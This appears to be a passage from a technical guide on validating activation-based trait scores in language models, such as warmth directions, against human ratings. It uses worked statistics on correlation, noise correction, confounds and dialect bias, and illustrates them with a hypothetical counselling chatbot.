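Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of replies that the score puts in the same order as the ratings. Five replies make ten pairs, and the score orders nine of them correctly (90%), while guessing would average half. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an accuracy of ½ + arcsin(0.55)/π, or about 69%. Many pairs in a real set have nearly equal ratings, and their order is mostly chance, so researchers can also report the accuracy for pairs whose ratings differ by at least one point.

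For texts with only two labels, the equivalent measure is the area under the curve (AUC). *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.832 for a valence direction built from nine short stories and their paraphrases. If we draw one positive and one negative sentence at random from its test collection, the positive one has the higher score 83% of the time. The AUC leaves out pairs with the same label, so it doesn't measure degrees of positivity.

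Measuring error in rating points requires converting scores to ratings. The best-fitting straight line for the five replies predicts a rating of 4 + 0.38 × (s − 4) for a score s, which gives 2.86, 3.24, 3.62, 4.00 and 6.28. The root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predictions and ratings, is 0.75 points.

A score can correlate with ratings and still be much higher or lower than they are. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compares automatic measures of how well a simplified legal sentence keeps its meaning with people's ratings on a ten-point scale. Most of the existing measures had a low to moderate correlation with the ratings but were several points off, usually too high. The paper treats overestimates as the worse error, because a lenient measure lets bad simplifications through while a strict one only rejects some good ones. Overestimating warmth is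 likewise the worse error for a service meant to catch cold replies.

Pearson's r is the best main statistic here because the correction for noisy ratings, described below, applies to it exactly. Pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to someone deciding whether to use the score.

### How pooling misleads

Suppose half the replies come from a cold instruction and half from a warm one, and the score and the ratings are unrelated within each condition. Suppose also that, in units of its standard deviation within a condition, each measure averages −2 for the cold replies and +2 for the warm ones. The variance of each measure over all the replies is then 1 from within the conditions plus 2² = 4 from the gap between them, for a total of 5. The covariance (the average product of the two measures' deviations from their means) is 0 from within the conditions plus 2 × 2 = 4 from the gap. The pooled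 correlation is therefore 4/5 = 0.80, even though the score doesn't predict the ratings within either condition.

More generally, if the condition means lie d standard deviations either side of the centre and the correlation within each condition is r_w,

pooled r = (r_w + d²)/(1 + d²)

| Correlation within each condition | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
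| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With d = 3, a score that ranks replies backwards within each condition still reaches 0.85.

Pooling can also hide agreement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models hold 100 ten-turn conversations each and rate their own wellbeing from 0 to 9 after every turn. Over the ten turns, the ratings rose while scores from a wellbeing probe fell. Once they adjusted for turn number, the two were positively associated in all eight models. The models rated themselves, so the study does not test the probe against readers, but drift over a conversation could distort readers' ratings in the same way.

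A related problem arises when each data point is an average. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares a measure of how predictable a text is with an LLM judge's fluency score. For three of its four models, the correlations are between −0.77 and −0.88, but each point is the average for one combination of condition, method and steering strength. The correlations therefore show how well the measure compares these combinations, and agreement on single texts could be much weaker.

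### Correlations within condition and prompt

The simplest remedy is to compare only replies to the same message under the same instruction. This means subtracting the group's average score from each reply's score, doing the same with the ratings, and correlating the resulting differences. The warmth protocol has two ordinary replies per message, so this tests whether the reply with the higher score also has the higher rating, and by how much. The 120 ordinary replies provide 60 such comparisons.

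The correlation over all the ordinary replies also matters, because the service will score replies to different messages. If replies about grief are warmer than replies about invoices, a score that captures this is useful. But if the correlation is 0.55 over all ordinary replies and only 0.10 among replies to the same message, the score mostly tracks the subject of the conversation.

A mixed-effects model does both jobs at once and uses the individual ratings. It combines fixed coefficients with random terms that vary from message to message, reply to reply and reader to reader:

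y_ij = β₀ + γ_c + β_W(s_i − s̄_m) + β_B s̄_m + u_m + t_i + r_j + e_ij

- y_ij is reader j's rating of reply i, which answers message m under instruction c.
- β₀ is the overall level, and γ_c is the average effect of the instruction (ordinary or one of the four requested levels).
- s_i is the reply's internal score, and s̄_m is the average score of the replies to its message.
- β_W is the number of rating points that go with one extra unit of score among replies to the same message. β_B is the same for differences between messages.
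- u_m, t_i and r_j are random terms for the message, the reply and the reader's generosity, and e_ij is the remaining error. Each has a mean of zero and its own variance.

γ_c accounts for the average difference between instructions, so β_W measures only the remaining agreement between score and ratings. If readers differ in how closely their ratings follow the score, the model also needs a separate slope for each reader, or the interval for β_W will be too narrow. Martorell and Bianchi used a similar model with terms for conversation, topic and turn, and standardised the probe scores within each language model.

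Researchers can turn the result into a correlation by fitting the model with and without the two score terms and comparing the variance of t_i, the lasting differences between replies. If that variance falls from 0.50 to 0.32, the score accounts for 0.18/0.50 = 36% of it, a correlation of 0.60 within messages. This figure needs no correction for noisy ratings because the model already separates lasting differences from readers' errors.

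A coefficient can be clearly above zero but too small to matter. In the cases where Martorell and Bianchi found a significant positive association before the rating question, the probe explained an average of only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings.

### Correcting for noise

Random error lowers a correlation, and this lowering is called attenuation. Suppose the observed score is x = X + e, where X is the score without random error, and the observed rating is y = Y + f. If the errors e and f are unrelated to each other and to X and Y, they add nothing to the covariance, so the covariance of x and y equals that of X and Y. But they do increase the variances. Reliability is the share of variance that isn't error, so the variance of x is the variance of X divided by its reliability, and likewise for y. Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

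observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

and therefore

true r = observed r/√(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the observed correlation is 0.55 and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the averaged ratings and 0.90 for the internal score, the corrected correlation is 0.55/√(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.65.

The formula can also rule out noise as the cause of a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes models' answers and found that the effects on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between models. On one set of questions, the reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models. Noise could therefore have lowered a true correlation by at most a quarter, far too little to explain values near zero.

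Even a perfect internal score cannot correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. If the true correlation and the score's reliability are both 1, the observed correlation can be at most the square root of the ratings' reliability. The table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the ten-reader averages.

| Reliability of one reader | Ceiling with one reader | Reliability of ten | Ceiling with ten readers |
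|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With a single-reader reliability of 0.30, a correlation of 0.55 would be perfect against one reader's ratings and mediocre against the average of ten.

A score can correlate with one reader, or one half of a panel, more strongly than two readers or two halves correlate with each other, because both sets of ratings contain noise and the score doesn't have to. The correlation between readers or halves, which is sometimes used as the upper limit for a score, is therefore too low. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that, on differences by ideology, two random halves of the survey's respondents correlated at 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This is still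 below the ceiling for a half, which is √0.35 ≈ 0.59.

### How reliable is the internal score?

A projection seems to have no random error, since the same text and the same direction give the same number every time. But the direction itself came from a particular set of contrast prompts, and another set would have given a different direction and different scores. The reliability of the score therefore has to be estimated by rebuilding the direction from split data:

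1. Divide the contrast prompts into two halves that share neither questions nor wordings of the instructions.
2. Build a direction from each half, at the same layer.
3. Score the same rated replies with both directions and correlate the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat with many random splits, average the correlations and apply the Spearman-Brown formula, because each half has only half the data. An average of 0.82 gives a reliability of 0.90.

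In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) did the first part of this for sentiment. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then split the other fifteen into halves 100 times, each time measuring the cosine between the two halves' directions. With activations from the last token, the average cosine ranged across models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

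Probes trained at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. The worst case was Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, where the cosine was 0.10 and the probe was right 62.5% of the time. So good classification doesn't show that a direction is reproducible. In all 23 comparisons, the probes' weights also agreed less between halves than differences of averages did, which is a reason to check a fitted score separately.

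Splitting only the questions, and not the instruction wordings, can make a score look almost perfectly reliable. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions from contrasting instructions wrapped around identical task texts. Directions from different halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995 when the instructions were the same, but directions from different wordings of the instructions had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More wordings could fix this, but more texts could not. Splitting five wordings of each instruction leaves only two or three per half, so the counselling service would do better to write ten.

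The correlation between two directions' scores is more useful than the cosine between the directions, because the cosine doesn't account for how the replies are spread. Two directions at a wide angle can rank replies almost identically if the replies differ mainly along a component the directions share.

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) instead splits each written response in two, scores both parts on the same axis and correlates the scores. This measures how uniform the texts are. A reply that opens with sympathy and ends with refund rules would lower the correlation even if the direction were perfect, so the correlation shouldn't go into the attenuation formula as the score's reliability.

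Without a check on sentence length, Said and colleagues' procedure would have chosen a layer of one model where the halves agreed at 0.94 for Yoruba. The sentiment direction at that layer was almost identical to a direction for length (cosine 0.997), so it was reliable but not a valid measure of sentiment.

### When the correction misleads

The corrected 0.65 applies to a hypothetical score built from unlimited contrast prompts. To find how well its actual score follows warmth as readers in general perceive it, the service should correct only for unreliability in the ratings, which gives 0.55/√0.80 = 0.61. Neither correction makes individual predictions more accurate.

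Correcting a correlation for noise in the ratings requires the reliability of the same ratings used to compute it. If a researcher correlates the score with ten-reader averages but divides by the square root of the single-reader reliability, the result is 0.55/√0.30 = 1.00, and a moderate score appears perfect. Similarly, correcting a correlation among ordinary replies requires the reliability for those replies, and correcting a correlation within messages requires the reliability within messages.

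The corrected correlation is unstable when reliability is low. Diallo and colleagues' ratings of surprise had a reliability of 0.28 for ten raters. An observed correlation of 0.45 with such ratings would become 0.85 after correction. If the true reliability were 0.18, the corrected value would be 1.06, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The formula also fails when the errors are related. Said and colleagues used it to predict how closely directions from original and translated texts should agree. For texts that a program had translated into English and back, agreement exceeded the prediction in all fifteen comparisons, probably because both versions came from the same sentences and shared their peculiarities. A fitted warmth score has a similar problem if the same readers rated the training and test replies. If those readers disliked exclamation marks, their dislike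 would affect both the score and the ratings and increase the correlation between them.

Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation first, then the corrected one along with the reliabilities of the score and the ratings. The correction is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* notes.

### Uncertainty and range

For a correlation of 0.55 from 120 replies, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.66. The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but the two ordinary replies to each message are likely to be similar. If the second reply added no information, there would be only 60 independent cases, and the interval would be 0.34 to 0.71.

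A bootstrap can estimate a 95% interval without guesswork. A program draws 60 messages at random from the original 60, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and takes all the replies to each. It draws 60 readers in the same way and recalculates the ratings, the correlation, the reliabilities and the correction. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling both messages and readers accounts for how the results might differ with messages from other users and ratings from another panel. Copies of the same reader agree perfectly, so the program must ignore their agreement when it estimates reliability.

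To compare the contrast score with the fitted score, the program should calculate both correlations in every round and record the difference, because the intervals for the two correlations can overlap even when one score is better in nearly every round.

The size of a correlation also depends on the range of the replies. Suppose a score correlates at r with ratings in one set, and its standard deviation in another set is u times as large. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter around it everywhere, the correlation in the other set is

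r·u/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.55, halving the spread of the scores lowers it to 0.31 and doubling the spread raises it to 0.80, while the error in rating points stays the same. Researchers should therefore report the standard deviations of the scores and ratings, and compare errors in rating points when two studies used different kinds of replies.

### Calibrating the score to the rating scale

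Calibration converts raw scores into predicted ratings. In a study of empathy described below, every raw score was negative, from about −24 to −10, and more empathetic texts scored closer to zero. Anchoring the scale to extreme prompts, as Karny and colleagues did, is a poor substitute for calibration. Their finding that users misjudged eleven of fifteen traits depends on treating a user's rating of 10 as equal to the highest score that a prompt could produce.

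The simplest conversion is a straight line, predicted rating = a + b·s, with a and b fitted to some of the messages and tested on the others. Monotone regression requires only that predictions never fall as the score rises. It sorts the replies by score and, wherever the ratings go down, replaces the neighbouring values with their average. In the example of five replies, the ratings in order of score are 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6. The 5 and 4 are out of order, so the predictions are 2, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 6. The RMSE falls from 0.75 to 0.32, but mostly because the method fits the random errors in these five replies. With 120 replies, a straight line is the better default unless the plot shows a clear curve and the monotone version has a smaller error on held-out messages.

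Calibrated predictions vary less than the ratings do. If ordinary replies have an average rating of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and r is 0.55, the typical error of a prediction is √(1 − 0.55²) = 0.84 points, compared with 1 point for predicting 5 every time. A reply's predicted rating would fall below 3 only if its score were more than 3.6 standard deviations below average, so an alarm set at 3 would almost never go off, even though people rate some replies that low. The service should instead set the alarm by checking, on held-out replies, how many cold replies each threshold catches and how many acceptable ones it flags.

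A calibration can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of reply, so researchers should compare predicted and actual ratings separately for each topic and for short and long replies.

### Direct tests, text by text

Very few studies have correlated projections with human ratings of the same generated passages. The only clear example appears to be *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025), which tested only 12 passages. Cadile used contrasting texts to build an empathy direction for Phi-3-mini, a small open model, and tested it on 12 of the model's own completions, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2 for empathy. The projections at layer 8 correlated with those scores at r = 0.71 (p = 0.010), and the rank correlation was also 0.71.

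With 12 texts, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. The paper does not describe who scored the completions, how many people did so or how well they agreed, so readers cannot estimate the highest correlation the ratings would allow or correct for unreliable ratings. Ten of the 12 completions were apparently at one end of the scale or the other, which makes a high correlation more likely. The choice of layer also needs an explanation, because layer 12 had separated empathetic from unempathetic texts slightly better in an earlier test. Empathy here meant willingness to abandon a task to help someone, which differs from how caring a text sounds.

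Cadile also ran the 12 texts through two other models and scored them with each model's own empathy direction. The correlations with the human ratings were −0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.18 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B, although both directions had separated the contrasting texts almost perfectly. With so few texts, these correlations are very uncertain too, but they suggest that a direction can separate contrasting texts well without matching readers' ratings.

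Other studies include most of what this comparison needs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each generated response and correlated their averages with several automatic scores, but the ratings measured overall quality, and the scores did not come from a trait direction.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) projected the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters onto 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B. They then compared each character's scores with volunteers' ratings of that character. The median correlation was 0.33 overall and 0.40 for the 195 traits whose relations to other traits were most alike in the model and in people. These correlations run across traits within one character, so they don't show whether the warmer of two characters gets the higher warmth score. The volunteers also rated characters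 they knew from whole films and books, while the scores came only from quoted lines. About 7% of the correlations on the 195 traits were negative, which Geng and colleagues attribute to characters who talk differently from how they behave. For example, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, but the volunteers saw him as a warm companion.

The closest large test uses sentences that people wrote. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, projected more than 19,000 sentences onto valence directions in a sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector but doesn't generate text. The rank correlations with human ratings were 0.64 to 0.70, and they hardly depended on which of three collections had supplied the direction. For arousal, the correlation was 0.65 on Facebook posts but only 0.36 on the *EmoBank* sentences. (The second figure was 0.42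 when the same sentences served to build and test the direction.)

Noisy ratings explain part of that gap. Krippendorff's α for arousal was 0.82 on the Facebook posts and 0.25 in *EmoBank*. If we treat α as the reliability of one rating and assume that *EmoBank*'s averages combine five, their reliability is about 0.63 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.79. Correcting for this noise raises the *EmoBank* correlation from 0.36 to about 0.46, still well below the uncorrected 0.65 for the Facebook posts.

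## Showing that the agreement concerns the trait

Suppose the warmth score correlates at 0.55 with readers' warmth ratings of the ordinary replies. A score that measured only positive sentiment might correlate just as strongly, because readers tend to find cheerful replies warm. Politeness, length and topic could also produce the correlation. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to measure these properties alongside warmth and test the score on texts where they do not vary together with warmth.

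### Two traits, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed the standard test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Any measurement reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so the test involves measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if different methods give similar results for the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it correlates more strongly with other measures of its own trait than with measures of other traits.

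The counselling service could add positivity as a second trait. It would build a positivity direction from its own contrast prompts and ask a second panel of ten readers to rate how positive each reply is. The table gives invented correlations for the 120 ordinary replies, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Warmth score | Positivity score | Warmth ratings | Positivity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
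| Warmth score | (0.90) | | | |
| Positivity score | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Warmth ratings | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| Positivity ratings | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The two methods must correlate clearly above zero for the same trait. Warmth passes this convergent test with 0.55, and positivity passes with 0.70.
2. That correlation must exceed those between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.50 and 0.65 here. Warmth fails, because its score predicts positivity ratings better than warmth ratings. Positivity passes.
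3. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, 0.85 and 0.70. Both traits fail. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure typical of research on individual differences.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Checking a pattern takes at least three traits.

The gap between 0.65 and 0.55 could be due to chance. If the 120 replies were independent, a standard test for two correlations that share a measure would give p ≈ 0.07. Because the service claims that its score measures warmth, it needs to show that the correlation with warmth is higher, and it has not shown this.

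*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two personality questionnaires answered by language models, and requires the same-trait correlation to exceed the cross-trait correlations by more than 0.40 on average. That rule is too strict for warmth and positivity, because readers see them as related and their ratings of the two correlate at 0.70. If a score followed only warmth and correlated with the warmth ratings at 0.55, it would still correlate with the positivity ratings at about 0.55 × 0.70/0.80 = 0.48, where dividing by 0.80 corrects for noise in the warmth ratings. The largest gap to expect is therefore about 0.07, and detecting it would take far more than 120 replies. The budget would be better spent on texts designed to vary warmth and positivity separately.

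Low correlations between different traits are not evidence of validity by themselves. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two automatic tools to profile the psychology of online posts. The tools' measures of the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average, and their measures of different traits were about as weakly related. The paper attributes the low agreement to calibration and concludes that neither tool confuses distinct traits. But differences in calibration don't affect a correlation, and two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern of low correlations.

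Separate panels for warmth and positivity guard against the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating a person gives. With a single panel, this effect could make the two traits look more alike than they are. Campbell and Fiske reprint an extreme case from 1934, in which pupils rated one another. Courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. For larger studies, Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates after allowing for measurement error.

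The fourth requirement matters when a developer uses several scores at once. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) found that adding personality directions to models' activations changed the five main personality traits together in patterns that differed from a standard model of human personality. Directions for warmth, sincerity and competence might likewise relate to one another differently than readers' ratings of those traits do.

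### Specificity among four affective states

Martorell and Bianchi had eight models rate themselves during conversations. They tested specificity with four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), each with its own probe and rating. Because the ratings are self-reports, the results are not evidence about readers, but the method works equally well with human ratings.

The researchers computed all four probe scores at the token where the model begins its numerical answer. They then estimated how strongly each rating was associated with each probe, adjusting for the turn of the conversation. The rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, close to the 8 expected by chance. In LLaMA 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

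On average, a rating's association with the probe for its own state was 0.08 standard deviations weaker than its strongest association with any of the other three probes. This comparison is biased against the matching probe, because the highest of three noisy estimates tends to be high by chance. Martorell and Bianchi therefore repeated it after shuffling which probe belonged to which state within each model. The real assignment did better than the shuffled ones (p = 0.013), so the ratings contain some information specific to their state, though usually too little to identify it.

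The probes were fairly distinct, so near-duplicates probably don't explain this result. The typical absolute cosine between two probe directions was 0.26, and differences in cosine explained only about 3% of the variation in how strongly ratings followed other states' probes. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores at the same token were almost uncorrelated. This pattern resembles a halo effect in human ratings.

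The counselling service can use the same procedure with warmth, positivity, politeness, formality and competence if it has a direction and a set of human ratings for each. It checks whether the ratings for each trait follow that trait's score more closely than the other four scores, then compares the average advantage with the results for shuffled assignments of ratings to scores. Five traits allow 120 assignments, while four would allow only 24, making the smallest possible p-value for a single model about 0.04.

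### Partial correlations

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree among replies that are equal on a third. Write r_sw for the correlation between the warmth score and the warmth ratings, r_sp for that between the warmth score and the positivity ratings, and r_wp for that between the two sets of ratings. The partial correlation is

(r_sw − r_sp·r_wp)/√((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_wp²))

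With the invented figures, the partial correlation is (0.55 − 0.65 × 0.70)/√(0.5775 × 0.51) = 0.18, so most of the apparent agreement about warmth disappears once positivity is held constant.

The partial correlation of 0.18 is probably still too high, because the positivity ratings are noisy. Holding the ratings constant does not hold positivity constant, and the remaining differences in positivity raise the correlation. Correcting all three correlations for noise in the ratings gives 0.61, 0.73 and 0.88, and the partial correlation drops to −0.06. Researchers who control for a badly measured alternative can easily conclude that their score tracks the trait when it doesn't.

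Controlling for too much is also a mistake. Length and topic are not part of warmth, so a good score should keep most of its correlation when researchers hold them constant. But readers may judge a reply warm partly because it is polite. Holding politeness constant would then remove some real warmth, so a low partial correlation would not show that the score is wrong. The service should report the correlation with no controls, with length and topic held constant, and with positivity and politeness also held constant.

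### Word counts and length

A bag-of-words model represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and ignores word order. If such a model predicts the warmth ratings as well as the internal score does, the service gains little from looking inside the language model.

The probes that Deas and McKeown trained on messages from warm and cold requests beat a bag-of-words model at most layers. But the bag-of-words model, which used up to 10,000 words, scored nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence on F1, a measure of classification performance that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Warmth therefore depended more on word choice, so a warmth probe is more open than a competence probe to the objection that it detects word choice rather than the trait.

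Messages from warm requests contained more tentative terms such as "wondering", "might" and "could", while those from cold requests contained more of "why", "just" and "even". This difference suggests politeness, and a probe trained on these messages may have learned to detect polite requests. A chatbot's replies contain few requests, so the same cues may not help there.

Warm messages were also 16 to 31% longer on average, depending on the model, but length can't explain the probes' accuracy of 80 to 90%. If lengths follow a bell curve with the spread that Deas and McKeown report, the best length cutoff would sort only about 57 to 61% of messages correctly.

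The service can fit a ridge regression that predicts the ratings of its own replies from word counts, length and punctuation, using the same training and test messages as for the internal score. It should then fit a second regression that also includes the internal score. Suppose the text features alone explain 25% of the variance in held-out ratings, and the two together explain 36%. The internal score then adds 11 percentage points that simple text features miss. This baseline is weak because 240 replies are too few to learn the meaning of many words, which the language model learned from an enormous amount of text. A second language model, discussed below, is a stronger baseline.

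### Random directions and shuffled labels

Projecting the replies onto random directions shows how large a correlation can arise when the direction wasn't chosen to measure warmth. The service might draw 999 random directions, correlate each set of projections with the ratings, and take the absolute value of each correlation, since neither end of a random direction stands for warmth. If nine of these values are at least as large as the warmth score's correlation, p is (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01.

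Some random directions will correlate surprisingly well with the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi note that in Gemma 3 a single entry of the activation accounts for a large share of the variance, so the score from almost any random direction mostly follows that entry. If that entry rises with reply length, and readers prefer longer replies, most random directions will correlate with the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi kept such entries from dominating their probes by dividing each entry of the direction by its variance within the two sets of training replies. Random directions should be scaled the same way.

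They also added directions to the activations of two LLaMA models during the self-ratings, using random directions as a control. In the 1B model, random directions shifted some ratings by almost 4 points out of 9. For three of the four states, at least 11 of the 20 random directions had a larger effect than the probe's direction.

Shuffling the labels gives a more demanding comparison. The program randomly labels one reply in each contrast pair as warm, then subtracts the averages as usual. The resulting directions come from the same replies and reflect the same differences in length and wording, but have no consistent connection with warmth. The real direction should match the human ratings better than nearly all of them.

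For a score fitted to ratings, the program should instead shuffle the ratings among replies to the same message and repeat the entire fit, including the choice of layer. The held-out correlation within messages should then average about zero. If it does not, information is leaking from the test replies into the fit. But none of these shuffles can rule out that the score tracks positivity rather than warmth. If the warm contrast replies are also more cheerful, the real direction will outperform the shuffled ones by tracking cheerfulness.

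### Matched texts

Matched texts separate warmth from other possible explanations for the agreement, such as good news or length. The four replies below combine warm and cold wording with good and bad news, and all have 10 to 12 words. The scores and ratings are invented.

| Reply | Wording | News | Internal score | Warmth rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You passed! I'm so happy for you. You worked hard for this." | Warm | Good | 3.0 | 6.0 |
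| "You didn't pass. I'm so sorry. You worked hard for this." | Warm | Bad | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| "You passed. The certificate is in your account, under 'Results'." | Cold | Good | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| "You didn't pass. The resit dates are in your account." | Cold | Bad | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Warm wording raises the readers' ratings by an average of 2.8 points, and good news raises them by 0.2. The internal score rises by 0.8 for warm wording and by 1.0 for good news. The score therefore responds more to the news than to the warmth, although it would still correlate with the ratings. One set of four is weak evidence, so the service might write 30 sets on different subjects.

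Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores from their emotion directions for Claude, so they removed the main components of neutral transcripts from those directions. They caution that some confounds from their dataset probably remain. This method can remove the effects of topic or format, which vary in neutral text, but it is unlikely to remove positivity from a warmth direction, because neutral text contains little positivity.

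To correct for positivity, the service could subtract the average activation of the bad-news replies from that of the good-news replies, then remove the resulting direction from the warmth direction in the same way. This also removes any part of warmth that lies along the positivity direction, so the service should check the corrected score against readers' ratings again on other replies.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote messages in which only a number changes. One begins "I just took X mg of tylenol", with X ranging from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores just before the model's reply changed with the dose. In another message, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that varied, but in later layers the score for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, despite the cheerful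 wording. A score that only detected emotional words could not have changed with the dose. The study does not compare these changes with people's ratings of the same messages, so it shows that the scores depend on meaning, but not that they change as much as readers' ratings would.

A warmth version of this test could keep the reply fixed and change only the user's message. The earlier example's reply, "You can always get another one", should score lower after the message about the dead pet than after the one about the mug. The scored words are identical, so their number and sentiment cannot explain a difference in score. Readers rate the reply after each message, and the service checks whether the score is lower where their ratings are lower.

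### When dialect changes the score

Deas and McKeown's results for African American Language, a variety of English associated with many African Americans, show why some matched texts need particular care. They scored 200 tweets in this variety and 200 in what they call White Mainstream English. For Llama-3.1 (8B), tweets that a separate classifier identified more strongly as African American Language tended to have lower scores for warmth (r = −0.32) and competence (r = −0.52).

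The two sets of tweets also differed in subject and tone, so Deas and McKeown repeated the test on parallel texts, which express the same content in both varieties. The texts in African American Language again scored lower, very consistently for competence (t = −24.78) and less strongly but still significantly for warmth (t = −3.89). A t-value depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the difference, so these figures do not show how much lower the warmth scores were.

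The result may reflect dialect bias, but the study's human judgements covered only messages written by the models. There are at least three possible explanations. Readers may find both versions equally warm, in which case the score is biased. They may instead find the African American Language version colder, in which case the score could match their ratings and reproduce their prejudice. The rewriting may also have changed the tone.

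Interpreting the lower scores would require warmth ratings of both versions from people who use African American Language and from people who don't. Each reader should see only one version of a text, so that the comparison doesn't reveal the purpose of the study. Fluent speakers of both varieties should separately check that the two versions mean the same. Researchers could then fit

score = a + b × rating + c × dialect

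where dialect is 1 for African American Language and 0 otherwise. A negative c means that the text gets a lower score than an equally warm text in the other variety. Researchers should fit the equation separately for each group of readers, and correct for noise in the ratings, which could otherwise produce a negative c in an unbiased score if the readers found one variety colder.

The score could agree closely with a general panel's ratings and still be unfair. If the panel rates African American Language as cold and speakers of it do not, the panel's ratings are a poor standard for texts by or for those speakers. The chatbot may seldom write in African American Language, but clients do, and a reply's activations depend on the message before it, so a client's dialect could affect the reply's score. To check, the service can place the same reply after the two versions of a client's message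 and see whether it scores lower after the one in African American Language.

### Reading or producing

The tests so far can show whether the score follows warmth, but not whether it reflects how the chatbot produced a warm reply. A language model computes the same activations for a text whether it wrote the text or is only reading it, as long as the preceding text is the same. A probe on the reply's tokens may therefore work as a text classifier, as it would on a reply that a person wrote.

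To test whether the chatbot's warmth score contains more than any capable reader could get from the text, researchers can have a second model read the same messages and replies. They build a warmth direction in that model in the same way, score the replies, and compare both sets of scores with the human ratings. If the second model's score predicts the ratings equally well, the test gives no sign that the chatbot's score contains anything more. Martorell and Bianchi cite a similar result from research on introspection, where Singh and colleagues matched several apparent demonstrations using classifiers given only the model's input.

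If the chatbot's own score matches human ratings better than the other model's score does, the chatbot may simply be the better reader. Researchers can check this by having both models write replies and having each model read all of them. These invented correlations with human ratings illustrate the problem.

| Reader | Replies written by model A | Replies written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.62 | 0.60 |
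| Model B | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A scores 0.10 higher than B on both A's replies and B's. The average is 0.56 whether a model reads its own replies or the other's, so writing a reply confers no advantage. In Cadile's test, the empathy score worked best in the model that had written the passages, but the other two models contributed no passages of their own, so the same comparison can't be made.

The warmth score can still be useful if the models tie. A service that only wants to flag cold replies can use whichever model detects them best, but it should not claim that the score shows anything about the chatbot's inner workings that the text does not.

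Scores taken before the reply begins avoid part of the problem, because there is no reply yet to classify. In the Claude study, emotion scores just before the reply predicted the scores over its first 20 tokens (the 0.87 given earlier) much better than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The early score therefore reflected more than the user's emotion. However, the comparison used only eight prompts, and the "loving" score rose before the reply in all of them. This shared rise may account for part of the 0.87.

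The figures are lower in Martorell and Bianchi's larger set of conversations. Across eight models, the median correlation between a probe's score at the token that opens a response and its average over that response was 0.45 for wellbeing and 0.32 to 0.37 for the other three states. In 23 of the 32 combinations of model and state, the opening score correlated more strongly with the same probe's score for the response than with any other probe's. Both studies compare internal scores with other internal scores, so neither shows that an early score predicts how readers will rate the full response.

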